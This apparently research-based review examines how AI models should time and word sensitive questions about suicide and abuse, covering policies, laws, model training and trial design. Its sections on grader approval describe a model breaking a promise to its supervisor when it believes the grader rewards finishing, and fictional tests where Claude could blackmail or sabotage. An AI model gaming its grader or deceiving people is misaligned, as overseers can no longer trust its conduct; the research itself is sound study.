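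The assistant should ask about suicide only to find out what support the user needs, and should decide what is safe to provide from the context it already has. In its rules on illicit requests, OpenAI says that the assistant should never ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. There is a good reason to apply this to self-harm too, because users who learn that answering "no" gets them information about a dangerous drug dose have an incentive to lie.

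OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates to the document. The December 2025 update added principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which the model should act early on credible risks and encourage teenagers to involve parents or other trusted adults. The August 2026 update clarified, among other things, how the assistant should relate to teenagers and handle false premises. Neither announcement mentions new rules for adults who hint at suicide. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* also calls for extra care when teenagers want the assistant to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour, so an assistant shouldn't promise secrecy to get an answer.

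Anthropic relies more on general values. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says Anthropic wants its model, Claude, to be exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful and caring. ChatAI's *Anthropic Updates Claude's Constitution With New Detail on Safety, Ethics, and Helpfulness* reports that Claude should direct users to emergency services or give basic safety guidance when a life is at risk.

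Anthropic has a separate protocol for suicide and self-harm. Automated systems check for signs of either, including in fiction and in requests for help with someone else's crisis. When they find any, the Claude app shows a banner listing crisis services in the user's region, while Claude stays supportive and encourages the user to contact other people. The banner doesn't depend on Claude asking the right question, so users can still see crisis services if Claude misjudges when to ask. The protocol doesn't specify whether Claude should ask directly about suicide.

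Common Sense Media tested Claude by posing as a teenager and found that Claude tended to remember earlier signs of distress when a later question seemed innocent. In one conversation, Claude asked whether the teenager had talked to a parent, doctor or counsellor. This question is useful after a disclosure because the answer shows what support the user has, and asking it encourages them to seek support.

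Clinicians who judged responses about mental health, emotional reliance and suicide for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. Any fixed rule for asking questions will therefore look wrong to some competent clinicians.

Keeping the conversation going is also controversial. *OpenAI Faces New Allegations in Teen's Death*, by Harrison Dupré, reports on a lawsuit by the family of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts. The family alleges that OpenAI twice relaxed its restrictions on discussing suicide and self-harm. These are allegations, but they point to a real risk in the rule proposed here. An assistant that asks about suicide, hears "yes" and simply keeps chatting may become a substitute for help. Each further turn should help the user reach a person who can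 intervene.

### What the law requires

Two American states have laws on companion chatbots that affect referrals to crisis services. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must publish its details. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they made these referrals, and they must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts.

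New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires reasonable efforts to detect and address expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including a referral to crisis services. Both laws depend on what the user expresses, and neither expressly requires a chatbot to ask about suicide or self-harm. An operator could comply by responding to explicit statements with a phone number, even if the chatbot never asks users who only hint at such thoughts what they mean. Referral counts would not show how many of those users were missed.

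The laws could also discourage operators from asking. An operator whose chatbot asks more often will hear more admissions and so make and report more referrals, which may make its product look more dangerous. Regulators who compare these numbers would need to know how often each chatbot asks.

### Asking people who did not agree to be screened

Someone who wants help with sleep hasn't agreed to a mental health assessment. If the assistant starts one anyway, they may feel watched and stop telling it anything personal. If every chat began with questions about suicide and abuse, millions of people would have to answer them to get a recipe or a spreadsheet formula. The research on harm can't justify that, because most of its participants had agreed to be asked.

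The proposed rule avoids most of this by having the model wait for a sign of risk before it asks. A friend who hears "they'd be better off without me" can ask what it means without first getting formal consent. OpenAI takes a similar approach to physical danger in video calls. The assistant should say nothing when a user walks away from a lit stove, but it should speak up when black smoke starts to rise from the pan.

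If a model waits for a sign before asking, it will miss people in danger who never give one. A health service can miss fewer of them by screening everyone, since its patients expect such questions and its staff can respond. A general assistant usually has neither advantage. It can instead tell users that they may bring up anything that affects their sleep, including how they have been feeling. This invites disclosure without demanding it, but it will miss people who would have disclosed only if asked directly.

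A company that wants health data could claim to see warning signs everywhere to justify asking for it. One proposed safeguard is to let the assistant ask only when the answer would change the help it gives, and to bar the operator from using the answer for advertising or profiling. However, users can't check for themselves whether a company follows these rules.

### Being honest about why it asks

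The gradual approach can become deceptive. An assistant might ask, "What are you looking forward to this year?" to find out whether the user is suicidal, while the user thinks the assistant is just making conversation. If the user asks why and the assistant says "just curious", it has lied. Even if the user doesn't ask, they may be giving information they would have withheld had they known the purpose.

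By default, OpenAI's Model Spec treats deliberately withholding important information as a form of lying and bars the assistant from pursuing goals that shape the conversation without disclosure and consent. Developers can override these defaults with explicit instructions, so users can't infer from the published rules that every product built on the model will be open about its questions.

An assistant should explain why it is asking a question when the subject is sensitive, when the purpose isn't obvious, or when the answer could lead to action outside the chat. It doesn't need to explain a question like "What time do you go to bed?" A useful test is whether the user would feel tricked if they later read the assistant's instructions.

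The questionnaire studies show little sign that explaining the purpose of a question makes people less honest. Hiding the link to depression hardly changed patients' scores in the study by Hu and colleagues, and giving reasons slightly raised the answer rate in the DataACC experiment. Neither study was about suicide or used a chatbot, so the effect could be larger when a chatbot asks about suicide. Someone who hears "I'm asking because I'm worried about suicide" may deny everything, and this risk is the strongest practical objection to openness. But designers who want to hide a purpose have no good evidence that it would produce more truthful answers.

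Users may care more about what could happen after they answer than about why the assistant is asking. If a user has named a trusted contact, the assistant should explain in a sentence or so, before asking, that a "yes" might lead the company to notify that person. If it doesn't know what the operator's monitoring might do, it should say so rather than promise that the answer will stay private. These warnings will lead some people to answer "no", but people who find out that an assistant misled them may never confide in a chatbot again.

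The assistant can also tell users the order of its questions. At the start of a health intake, it could say, "I'll begin with your sleep and get to more personal questions later. You can skip any of them." This keeps the benefit of starting gently, if there is one, and lets users decide early whether they want to answer the more personal questions. A research interviewer may have to withhold the exact hypothesis so that people don't tailor their answers to it. It can still name the sensitive subjects beforehand and explain the hypothesis at the end, when participants can withdraw their answers.

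## Building and training a model to sequence sensitive questions

A developer could put the rule for choosing the next question straight into a model's instructions, but models don't always do as they are told. The voice interviewer, for example, often combined several questions despite being told to ask one at a time. Developers have four main ways to get more control:

| Approach | What picks the next question | What happens at each turn |
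|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | A question tree written by clinicians | The program finds its place in the tree, a language model words the question, and the answer decides the next branch |
| Separate controller | A program or model that doesn't write the reply | The controller estimates the user's state and chooses a move, then a language model writes it out |
| Training on expert conversations | A model trained to continue as a clinician would | The model reads the conversation and writes a likely next question |
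| Reinforcement learning | A model trained on the scores of whole practice conversations | The model asks whatever has tended to lead to a high score |

Most of the systems below conduct psychiatric interviews, and much of the evidence comes from patients simulated by language models. None of the comparisons varies only the order of the questions.

### A fixed script in the model's words

*MAGI* (Bi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) automates the MINI, a structured interview that clinicians use to check for major psychiatric disorders. One component tracks the place in the question tree and decides when to move on. Others word the questions, check whether each reply answers the question, and write up the diagnosis. For example, the system might ask someone who has mentioned hobbies whether their favourite activities have felt less rewarding lately. Any sign of suicidal thoughts leads straight to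 more detailed questions about self-harm, much as the proposed rule would require.

Experts rated these interviews slightly higher than those of a single model that followed the same tree, with scores on a five-point scale of 3.50 versus 3.37 for completeness and 3.46 versus 3.31 for guiding the conversation. The patients were simulated, so the ratings don't show whether real people would be more honest.

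A script also makes the record easier to check. In a separate test on 1,002 sessions, GPT-4o judged suicide risk from finished transcripts. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.39 to 0.94 when it had to check the evidence criterion by criterion. This gain comes from reading the answers more carefully rather than asking better questions.

MAGI doesn't accept a refusal, which is a drawback for sensitive questions. If the person tries to change the subject, the system stays on the question, and if the answer is still ambiguous, it offers a choice between two set answers. In the questionnaire on partnership and sexuality, some students quit when they couldn't skip a question. A developer could keep the tree and add "I'd rather not say" as a branch.

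### A separate controller

A controller can choose from more than one path. The counselling system *PsyProbe* (2026) uses a model of the user's state to help select the type of reply, such as an open question. It then plans the reply's goal, main points and tone before writing it. The developer can log that plan, and a safety check can block a bad question before the user sees it.

The controller can also be partly trained. *Learning When to Ask* (2025) alternates mandatory questions with extra ones that a learned policy proposes and a safety layer checks. *AURA* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to surveys, with five types of follow-up that include asking for an example, asking for more depth and opening a new topic. In one illustration, asking for an example turns "Classes can be challenging" into a complaint about a named professor's lectures in a numbered course. A survey designer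 may want that detail, but it identifies the lecturer and probably narrows down who the student is. A controller trained to get specific answers would learn to ask for such details.

*From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) gives the interviewing model more freedom by letting it choose both the content and the order of its questions. The model keeps a private notepad with the evidence so far, the unresolved points and a plan for the next one to three questions. Its written guidance for guarded users recommends asking shorter questions and respecting refusals. If the model detects urgent danger, it can call a safety tool that stops the interview, shows a fixed referral message and flags the session for human review.

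The researchers tested the system on 101 adult volunteers in Iran. In 79.6% of cases, it agreed with experts on whether a transcript supported any diagnosis, compared with 65.4% for the same model with simpler instructions. With about 50 people in each group, this gap could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.11 by a simple comparison of the percentages). Part of the gap also comes from a second model that reads the finished transcript, since that model agreed with the experts more often even on identical interviews.

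The ratings of the interviews are more relevant to question order. Experts gave the notepad interviewer higher marks for rapport and flow but slightly lower marks for diagnostic inquiry (3.53 versus 3.68 out of 5), which suggests that a pleasant conversation can still leave out important questions. They also had concerns about how it handled a crisis in two of its 49 interviews.

### Learning from expert interviews

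Developers can also train a model on what clinicians said. *Controllable Clinical Conversations*, a thesis on automating trauma interviews, labels each of the clinician's remarks by its function, such as empathy, clarification or validation. The system predicts the next label and writes a remark to fit it. The thesis compares a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with GPT-4o, which received only prompts. It reports that the labels made the next remark more consistent with the structure of a human-led interview.

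Imitating clinicians is a sensible way for a model to learn tone and transitions, but the model would also copy their mistakes. A model trained on the recorded British psychiatric appointments would learn to ask about suicidal thoughts in a way that encourages patients to say "no". If a patient hid suicidal thoughts, the transcript would show only that the psychiatrist asked, heard "no" and moved on, so nothing would mark the exchange as a failure.

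Recordings also show only the order the clinician chose, not what the same patient would have said if the question had come ten minutes earlier. A model trained on them can therefore learn when clinicians usually ask a question, but not when they should ask it.

### Reinforcement learning over whole conversations

In reinforcement learning, the model holds many practice conversations, a grader scores them, and training makes the choices in the higher-scoring conversations more likely. The model therefore doesn't need an expert to copy. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026) used this method to train a small Gemini model with simulated patients, aiming for accurate diagnosis, patient-centred communication and safety.

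In the main test, 32 psychiatrists played patients in 60 scenarios, each run once with the trained model and once with the original. Both models had the same detailed instructions to build rapport, take a history and screen for danger. Another 15 psychiatrists, who didn't know which model was which, preferred the trained model's interview in 46 of the 60 pairs. On average, they rated its clinical skills 3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.32 for the original. This is the best evidence here that training can improve interviews beyond what instructions alone achieve.

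Training also reduced the number of missed emergencies, but too many remained. In 256 simulated cases designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, the trained model underestimated an acute risk in 12.9%, down from 30.5%. In ordinary simulated intakes, it still left out at least one critical question 60.6% of the time. A filter that checks the model's messages for harmful content can't catch these omissions, because the model has written nothing harmful.

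The trained model also took a median of 60 turns, compared with 8, so some of its advantage may come from asking more questions rather than from asking them in a better order. The psychiatrists were playing a role and had no reason to leave early. If 2% of real users left at each turn, about 85% would remain after 8 turns but only 30% after 60. A model that asks about suicide at turn 50 could therefore score very well in this test even if few of the users who need that question would stay long enough to be asked.

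### A decision about someone whose state is hidden

In all four approaches, the user's state affects what the assistant should do, but the assistant sees only the user's messages. Researchers call this problem a partially observable decision process. *PsyInterviewee* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a useful way to divide that state for simulated interviewees. The facts about the person stay fixed during the interview, while their willingness to disclose them and their manner of answering can change with every question.

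With distress added, a turn works like this:

1. The assistant estimates what may be true of the user, how willing they are to say it and how upset they are.
2. It chooses a move, such as asking, requesting permission, offering help or stopping.
3. It reads the reply and revises its estimates.
4. It repeats this, aiming for the highest expected total reward over the rest of the conversation.

The total reward over a conversation matters because some moves help only in later turns. A model rewarded only for what the next reply reveals would never learn to ask permission first. The model also has to learn when it has enough information. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) therefore separates which information the model requests, when it stops and what it does afterwards.

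Revising the estimates keeps the assistant from treating a denial as proof. In the sleep example's invented figures, 30% of users who say their family would be better off without them have suicidal thoughts, and 60% of those admit it when asked. If nobody else says yes, then out of 100 such users, 12 have these thoughts but deny them, and 70 truthfully say no. The chance that a user who says no has suicidal thoughts is therefore 12 ÷ 82, or about 15%. That is half the original 30%, but still far too high for the assistant to disregard the remark about their family.

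### A reward and two sequences

The reward tells the model which conversations to prefer. Here is an illustration with invented weights:

reward = 3 × needed disclosures − unneeded disclosures − rise in distress − 5 if the user leaves before hearing about help − 20 if the assistant misses a danger

A needed disclosure is true and changes the help that the assistant gives. Distress runs from 0 to 10.

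In the earlier example, the user sleeps with the bedroom door locked. In a restrained sequence, the assistant asks permission, learns that a stepfather used to come in at night and died years ago, and stops there. The assistant needs both facts because they point to help for people with frightening memories and suggest that the stepfather is no longer a danger. In an extractive sequence, the assistant goes on to ask what he did, how old the user was, how often it happened, who else knew and whether anyone told the police. The user answers every question and then closes the chat.

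| | Restrained | Extractive |
|---|---|---|
| Needed disclosures | 2 | 2 |
| Unneeded disclosures | 0 | 5 |
| Rise in distress | 1 | 4 |
| Leaves before hearing about help | No | Yes |
| Missed danger | No | No |
| Score if only disclosure counts | 2 | 7 |
| Score with the full reward | 5 | −8 |

If the developer rewards disclosure alone, training will favour the extractive sequence by 7 points to 2. The full reward reverses this result, and would still do so, by 6 points to 1, if the user had stayed and neither sequence had caused distress. The penalty for unneeded disclosures is therefore useful when the other harms are hard to measure.

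The penalty for missed danger keeps the model from avoiding hard questions altogether. Suppose that asking about suicide raises distress by one point on average, and that 60% of affected users admit their thoughts, which prevents a miss. If the chance that a user has such thoughts is p, the expected gain from asking is

0.6p × (3 + 20) − 1 = 13.8p − 1

The gain is positive when p is above about 7%, so the model would ask the user who says his wife would be better off without him (p = 30% in the example) but not someone who mentions only bad sleep (p = 2%). Without the penalty for missed danger, the gain would be 1.8p − 1, and the model would ask only if p were above 56%.

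The reward gives no points for a truthful "no", because otherwise the model could earn them by asking every user about suicide, abuse and drugs. Small choices like this can matter as much as the weights, and a developer may not notice a mistake until the model has exploited it.

### What the grader can't see

Using the formula requires counting its terms. In a real conversation, a grader can count the disclosures but usually can't tell which are true. Checking them against medical records or blood tests would raise privacy problems.

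Distress is just as hard to label. The developer can ask users how they feel, but those who have left won't answer, and asking after every turn would change the conversation. Users' comfort is a poor substitute for a distress label, as the empathetic chatbot that collected personal data showed.

If a user admits to suicidal thoughts at turn 40, a single score at the end of the conversation doesn't show which earlier turns helped. A developer can score every turn instead, but a grader that sees one turn at a time may score a soothing remark higher than a necessary question. It would make sense to score each turn only on what a grader can judge from that turn alone, such as whether the model asked one question at a time, and to score distress, dropout and missed danger at the end.

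### How simulated users can reward the wrong order

Developers know the true answers a simulated user could give because they wrote them, but they also wrote the rules for when the user reveals them. *PatientAct* (2026) gives its simulated therapy client a trust score that starts at 2.5 out of 4. The score drops if the therapist pushes for a disclosure before the client is ready, and stays the same after a reasonable follow-up question. *Doctor-R1* (2025) instructs its simulated patient not to reveal all the key information at once and to disclose deeper concerns gradually.

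A model trained with such patients will probably learn to start gently, because the patients' instructions cause gentle openings to earn more reward. The developer would not learn from this whether real people respond that way. If the simulated users instead judged each question relative to the previous one, as in the anchoring explanation of Acquisti and colleagues, the same training could produce a model that opens with its most intrusive question.

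Testing with human actors doesn't necessarily remove this assumption. In the study by Schmidgall and colleagues, psychiatrists playing patients held back key facts until they judged that the model had built rapport and asked the right questions. They were following the scenario, so their behaviour can't show whether rapport has to come first with real patients.

Replacing the language model that plays the patient does not help much either. *MIND* (2026) describes a model trained to conduct psychiatric consultations. Its diagnoses were right 69.0% of the time when one language model played the patient, and 67.4% and 66.1% when two others did, compared with 53.4%, 52.1% and 50.8% for the original model. The gain therefore does not depend on one model's style of answering. But the patient profiles in all three tests were written using the same method, so any mistaken assumption in them would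 have carried over from one test to the next.

Training with simulated users can also reward leading questions. According to Zhang and colleagues, some simulated users adapt well to the interviewer but accept the interviewer's assumptions as fact. If the assistant asks "Did your uncle hurt you?" and the simulated user goes along with it, a careless grader records a disclosure of abuse. Training would then teach the model to suggest abuse to real people. Their own simulator checks each answer against a fixed profile. One model judge gave it 3.96 out of 5 for keeping to the facts and gave four other simulators 2.50 to 3.47. A different judge also ranked it first but gave it only 3.11, so the absolute scores depend heavily on the judge.

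A developer could train the model with simulated users who follow different rules. Some would answer a direct question at once, some would deny everything until the assistant asked again, and some would leave after three dull questions. If the order the model learned changed whenever the mix of users changed, the developer would know that the order came from assumptions about the users. This would not settle whether simulated users can stand in for real ones in a safety test.

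### Learning to please the grader

Even with a good reward, the model may learn to seek the grader's approval instead of serving the user's interests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by training two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set says that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other says the reverse. If each copy then does more of what its documents say the grader rewards than the other copy does, the model is responding to its beliefs about the grader.

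The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one coding task, the model could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The figures for an earlier version were 40% and 24%, so the model had become more sensitive during training to what it believed the grader rewarded.

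Nobody has run this test on an interviewer, but a model that believes its grader counts expressions of sympathy might say "That sounds really hard" before every intrusive question. If it believes the grader penalises distress, it might avoid asking about suicide whenever a user sounds sad. Either problem could look like good interviewing in a transcript.

More training of the same kind may not help because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, a model that follows the grader and one that follows the developer's intentions behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right thing. Reading the model's written reasoning can sometimes reveal which kind it is, but this method is becoming less reliable. Lindsey (2026) notes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

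A second grader helps only if it checks for different things. In the psychiatric intake study, the trained model also did better when a model from another company graded the simulated interviews and when psychiatrists graded the acted ones. This makes it unlikely that the trained model had just learned one grader's quirks. But all of these graders judged transcripts, so they could all miss a habit that reads well but upsets people.

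A developer can also limit the damage by leaving some decisions to a program separate from the trained model. That program could show crisis services whenever it detects a sign of danger, as the Claude app does, and could enforce a user's refusal to discuss a subject. A model that had learned to avoid upsetting questions would still miss chances to ask them, but it couldn't stop the program from showing the user where to get help.

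### Training on cases or on reasons

Developers can write training examples that only show a model how to behave, or examples that also explain why. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) compared these methods on fictional dilemmas in which Claude could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of the assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced Claude's rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

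A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faced a dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice, worked at least as well. The quality of the answers accounted for most of the effect. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles, the rate was 19%. The advice conversations improved the test score and reduced misbehaviour in separate audits, while training on cases that resembled the test improved only the test score.

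For an interviewer, a plain example would be a chat in which a user says his wife would be better off without him and the assistant asks about suicide. In a version with reasons, the assistant would add that it is asking because of that remark. Kutasov and colleagues studied explanations addressed to the user, not private reasoning, so such examples would also teach the assistant to be open about its purpose. In the equivalent of the advice conversations, a trainee nurse might ask when to raise abuse with a patient whose husband is in the room.

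This might not carry over. Lindsey warns that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that models trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored similarly on realistic tests to models trained on documents about badly behaved AI. Kutasov and colleagues got lasting improvements from documents, which conflicts with this. OpenAI's result is also weaker evidence against the advice conversations, because they are chats rather than documents.

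Neither Kutasov and colleagues nor Lindsey studied question order. Blackmail is also easier to train against in one respect, because it is nearly always wrong, whereas the same question about abuse can be right for one user and wrong for another. Teaching the model reasons therefore looks more useful here, since a list of cases can't cover every combination of hint, purpose and privacy. But this variation also makes bad reasons more dangerous, because a model that had learned "people open up once they trust you" might apply it to a user who needs a direct question immediately.

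Kutasov and colleagues think it sensible to train directly on a narrow problem. Asking one question at a time and avoiding wording that invites a "no" are probably narrow enough to teach this way, by example. Deciding whether an answer is needed at all takes broader judgement, so examples of it should include the reason. The developer should also keep one sensitive subject, such as debt, out of the training examples to test whether the model has learned the principle behind them. It hasn't if it asks well about suicide and drugs but pries into a user's debts without a reason.

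## Testing whether a sequence is safe and gets honest answers

Even after training a model to ask about abuse gently, a developer needs a randomised trial with real people to find out whether users answer truthfully and whether they regret answering a week later. Tests with simulated users are cheaper and should come first, but they measure only the model's behaviour.

### A trial of one question in two places

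Suppose an AI system asks ten questions in a health intake, and the developer wants to know whether the question about past abuse should come third or ninth. Past abuse is a better subject for a first trial than suicide, because asking about it six questions later is unlikely to put anyone in danger. The participants learn the topics beforehand and agree to answer personal questions. Before the first question, a computer randomly assigns each participant to one of the two orders. The other nine questions stay in the same order, and the wording of all ten is the same for both groups.

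Keeping the wording fixed is harder in a chat than on a form. A model that writes its own questions might ask about abuse more gently after eight friendly turns, so the trial would compare wordings as well as positions. The developer should therefore write the questions in advance and let the model add only short, neutral acknowledgements. Follow-up questions should come at the end, because a long exchange about drinking could delay the abuse question for some people. These rules make the chat stiffer than a real product. A second trial could compare the better fixed order with an assistant that chooses its own questions, though it would not show how much of any difference came from order.

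A study that uses only one question order can show little about the effect of order. In *MATE*, Hong, Choi and colleagues (2025) had 82 Korean participants answer 33 questions that went from shallow to deep, while a chatbot answered the same questions about itself. Participants rated how close they felt to the chatbot after every eleven questions, and the ratings changed clearly from one set to the next. But everyone got the questions in the same order, so the change could have come from spending 45 minutes with the chatbot.

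The trial would record these outcomes for everyone who was randomised:

| Outcome | When | What the researchers record |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | During the chat | The last question each person reached |
| Answers | During the chat | Yes, no, declined or not reached, for every question |
| Distress | Before, straight after and the next day | A rating from 0 to 10 |
| Regret | After a week and after a month | Whether people wish they had said less, and whether they delete an answer |
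| Help | After a month | Whether people wanted help, were offered it and received it |

The rating before the chat matters because some people arrive upset. Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *AttuneBench*, show that such measurements are practical in free conversation. Their 11 participants rated 20 emotions before and after each of 200 chats with language models, and could also mark the turn at which their mood shifted. These marks would help a researcher tell whether the abuse question or something else had upset a person. Participants could also ask for a different topic if the assigned one was distressing. A trial of question order should offer a similar option and count how often people use it, since making more people avoid the subject is a drawback that the answers alone would not reveal.

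People who leave early rarely fill in the second distress rating. The researchers can send them a single follow-up question, but many will ignore it, so the researchers should report the results both as if none of the missing people were upset and as if all of them were. Suppose that 5% leave in one order and 15% in the other, and that in each order 10% of those who stay are upset. If everyone who left was upset, the totals are 14.5% and 23.5%, a difference of nine points that the ratings from those who stayed would not show.

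Regret is difficult to measure because asking people about it may prompt it. Both groups get the same question, so the comparison is still fair, but the overall rate of reported regret may be too high. Deletions are better evidence of strong regret, though many people who regret an answer won't bother to delete it.

### Checking whether the answers are true

If clearly more people answer "yes" to the abuse question in one order, the researchers still need outside evidence to tell whether the extra "yes" answers are true.

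Records are the most direct check, as in the comparison of graduates' answers with their university grades. They exist for debts, hospital visits and convictions, but many people never report abuse to anyone who would record it, so a missing record doesn't prove that a "yes" is false. People who agree to a record check before the interview may be more honest than usual because they know a lie could be discovered. If researchers ask for permission after the interview, people who lied have a reason to refuse. Asking afterwards and reporting the refusals for each order is probably better, since an order that produces more lies may also produce more refusals.

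Biological tests can check some answers about drugs and alcohol. A urine test typically detects cocaine for a few days after use, while a hair test can cover about three months. Neither can confirm that someone tried cocaine once at university. The dose, the person's body and the laboratory's cut-off all affect the result, so a negative test is weak evidence that someone who reported using a small amount lied. Some participants will drop out if they have to post samples from home, and no biological test exists for abuse or suicidal thoughts.

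Repeated interviews can reveal contradictions. If a person says in March that a partner has hit them and in April that no partner ever has, one of the answers is wrong. But matching answers don't prove honesty, because the person may lie both times, and the first interview may influence the second. This check works well for questions about whether something has ever happened, but poorly for questions about current suicidal thoughts, because a person may truthfully answer "yes" one day and "no" the next.

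Indirect questioning hides each person's answer from the researcher. In a list experiment, half the participants see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus a sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many are true of them, and the difference between the two averages estimates the share of people to whom the sensitive statement applies. This estimate is much less precise than one from a direct question. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1, detecting a five-point difference between two question orders takes about 12,500 people in each of four groups (two orders, each with both lists). With a direct question, detecting a rise from 20% to 25% takes only about 1,100 people per order. The crosswise model, another indirect technique, can also produce false admissions, as it did in Höglinger and Jann's prediction game.

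A practical trial could include one sensitive question on a topic with good records, such as unpaid debts, and check the answers of everyone who gives permission against those records. If an order makes people more truthful about debts, that is modest evidence that it does the same for abuse. The admissions of abuse would still be unverified, and the researchers should say so.

### How many people the trial needs

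The number depends mostly on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. For a yes-or-no outcome,

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the shares expected in the two groups. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of a false alarm in a two-sided test, which looks for a difference in either direction. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% power).

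Suppose that 94% of people answer a question in one order and 90% in the other, roughly the gap between rising and falling order in the DataACC experiment. The formula gives

7.84 × (0.94 × 0.06 + 0.90 × 0.10) ÷ 0.04² ≈ 717 people per group

Rare experiences need far more. If 6% report one in the first order and 5% in the second,

7.84 × (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 8,150 people per group

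If an outcome occurs in 5% of people, a trial with 717 people per group would have the same 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the question order raised that rate to about 8.7% or more. The trial could therefore show which order gets more answers but still miss an important change in admissions of abuse.

The same applies to regret, which may also be rare, and some people won't answer the follow-up. If 30% don't reply after a week, the developer has to recruit about 11,600 people per group to end up with 8,150. Recruiting more people doesn't correct the bias if those with the most to regret are the ones who don't reply.

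Comparing distress ratings takes fewer people than comparing yes-or-no answers, because each rating carries more information. With a standard deviation of 2.5 points, about 390 people per group are enough to detect a difference of half a point. But failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that an order is safe, since a trial of 20 people would rarely find one even if it existed. The researchers should decide beforehand how much extra distress would be acceptable, perhaps half a point, and call the order acceptable only if the whole confidence interval lies below that limit.

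Serious harm may be too rare for any affordable trial to detect. If nobody in a group of 717 comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ 717, or 0.4%. At that rate, a product with millions of users would seriously harm thousands of them.

### When to stop, and whom to call

The trial needs rules for stopping a single conversation and for stopping the whole study. The assistant should stop asking sensitive questions when the participant wants to stop, when distress rises by three points or more, or when an answer suggests danger. In the last case, a trained person should contact the participant within minutes, so researchers need to collect each participant's location and contact details before the chat.

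Any sign of danger must override the assigned order. If a participant in the late group hints two minutes in that they are currently experiencing violence, the assistant asks about it straight away. The analysis still counts that person in the late group, because moving people between groups according to what they say would undo the randomisation. The results will then slightly understate the difference between the two orders, which is an acceptable trade-off.

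An independent committee could review distress ratings across the whole study after the first 100 people in each group. Suppose the researchers expect 5% of people to have a rise of three points or more, and agree to pause recruitment if a group has ten or more such cases. If the true rate in a group is 5%, that group would trigger a pause by chance about 3% of the time. If the true rate is 15%, it would trigger a pause about 94% of the time. A single serious event, such as a suicide attempt soon after the chat, should also pause recruitment until the committee has investigated.

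If one order seems to get better answers, the committee should be slower to stop the trial than it would be for suspected harm. Testing five times during a trial at the usual 5% level raises the chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist to about 14%. A common solution is to require p < 0.001 at every test before the final one. The committee can act on weaker evidence of harm, because pausing a trial needlessly does much less harm than hurting participants.

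A promise to call someone may change who takes part and what they admit. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) reports a survey in which people ranked six possible AI responses to a message about wanting to die. They were split on connecting the user to a human immediately, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last. People without suicidal thoughts in the past year ranked crisis resources or a handoff an average of 1.30 places above continued conversation. Among people with at least two markers of risk, the gap was only 0.07 places. Researchers should still make the call, but they should tell people what would trigger it before they agree to take part, and report how many then decline.

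Excluding everyone at risk is reasonable for the first few hundred participants, but a trial that never includes people with suicidal thoughts or recent abuse can't show that the question order is safe for them. The researchers could admit these people, with clinicians on duty, once the early results look acceptable.

### What current benchmarks score

A developer can first test the model on conversations that involve nobody at risk. Several mental-health benchmarks now use whole conversations, but few score the timing of the model's questions.

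VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots handle suicide risk, uses a language model to play users with different histories and levels of risk. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) report in *VERA-MH* that the test now has 100 of these simulated users and that another model grades each conversation on five criteria: whether the chatbot detects possible risk, confirms it with a question, guides the user to human care, is supportive, and respects the limits of AI. One clear, direct question about suicidal thoughts can earn full marks for confirming risk, but the rubric gives no direct credit for asking it at turn 3 instead of turn 18.

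The grading is fairly reliable. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues had clinicians rate 90 conversations from an earlier version. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), agreement was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between the grading model and their consensus. When two clinicians disagreed, though, the most common split was between best practice and a high potential for harm.

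Clinicians faulted the chatbot for missing signs of risk in only 1.5% of their ratings, but in 53.3% they faulted it for never confirming whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was unsafe. This suggests that a chatbot can detect danger and still not ask about it, although the models tested (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3) are no longer the newest.

Newer models do better but are still uneven at exploring the risk. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 combinations of model, instructions and reasoning setting on 200 simulated cases. The average score was 99.8 out of 100 for clinical judgement and 79.9 for exploring the risk, where scores ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. GPT-5.5 did best overall, and Claude Fable 5 did best on the two risk measures combined. The grading model agreed with the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, while pairs of clinicians agreed with each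 other on 89.4%.

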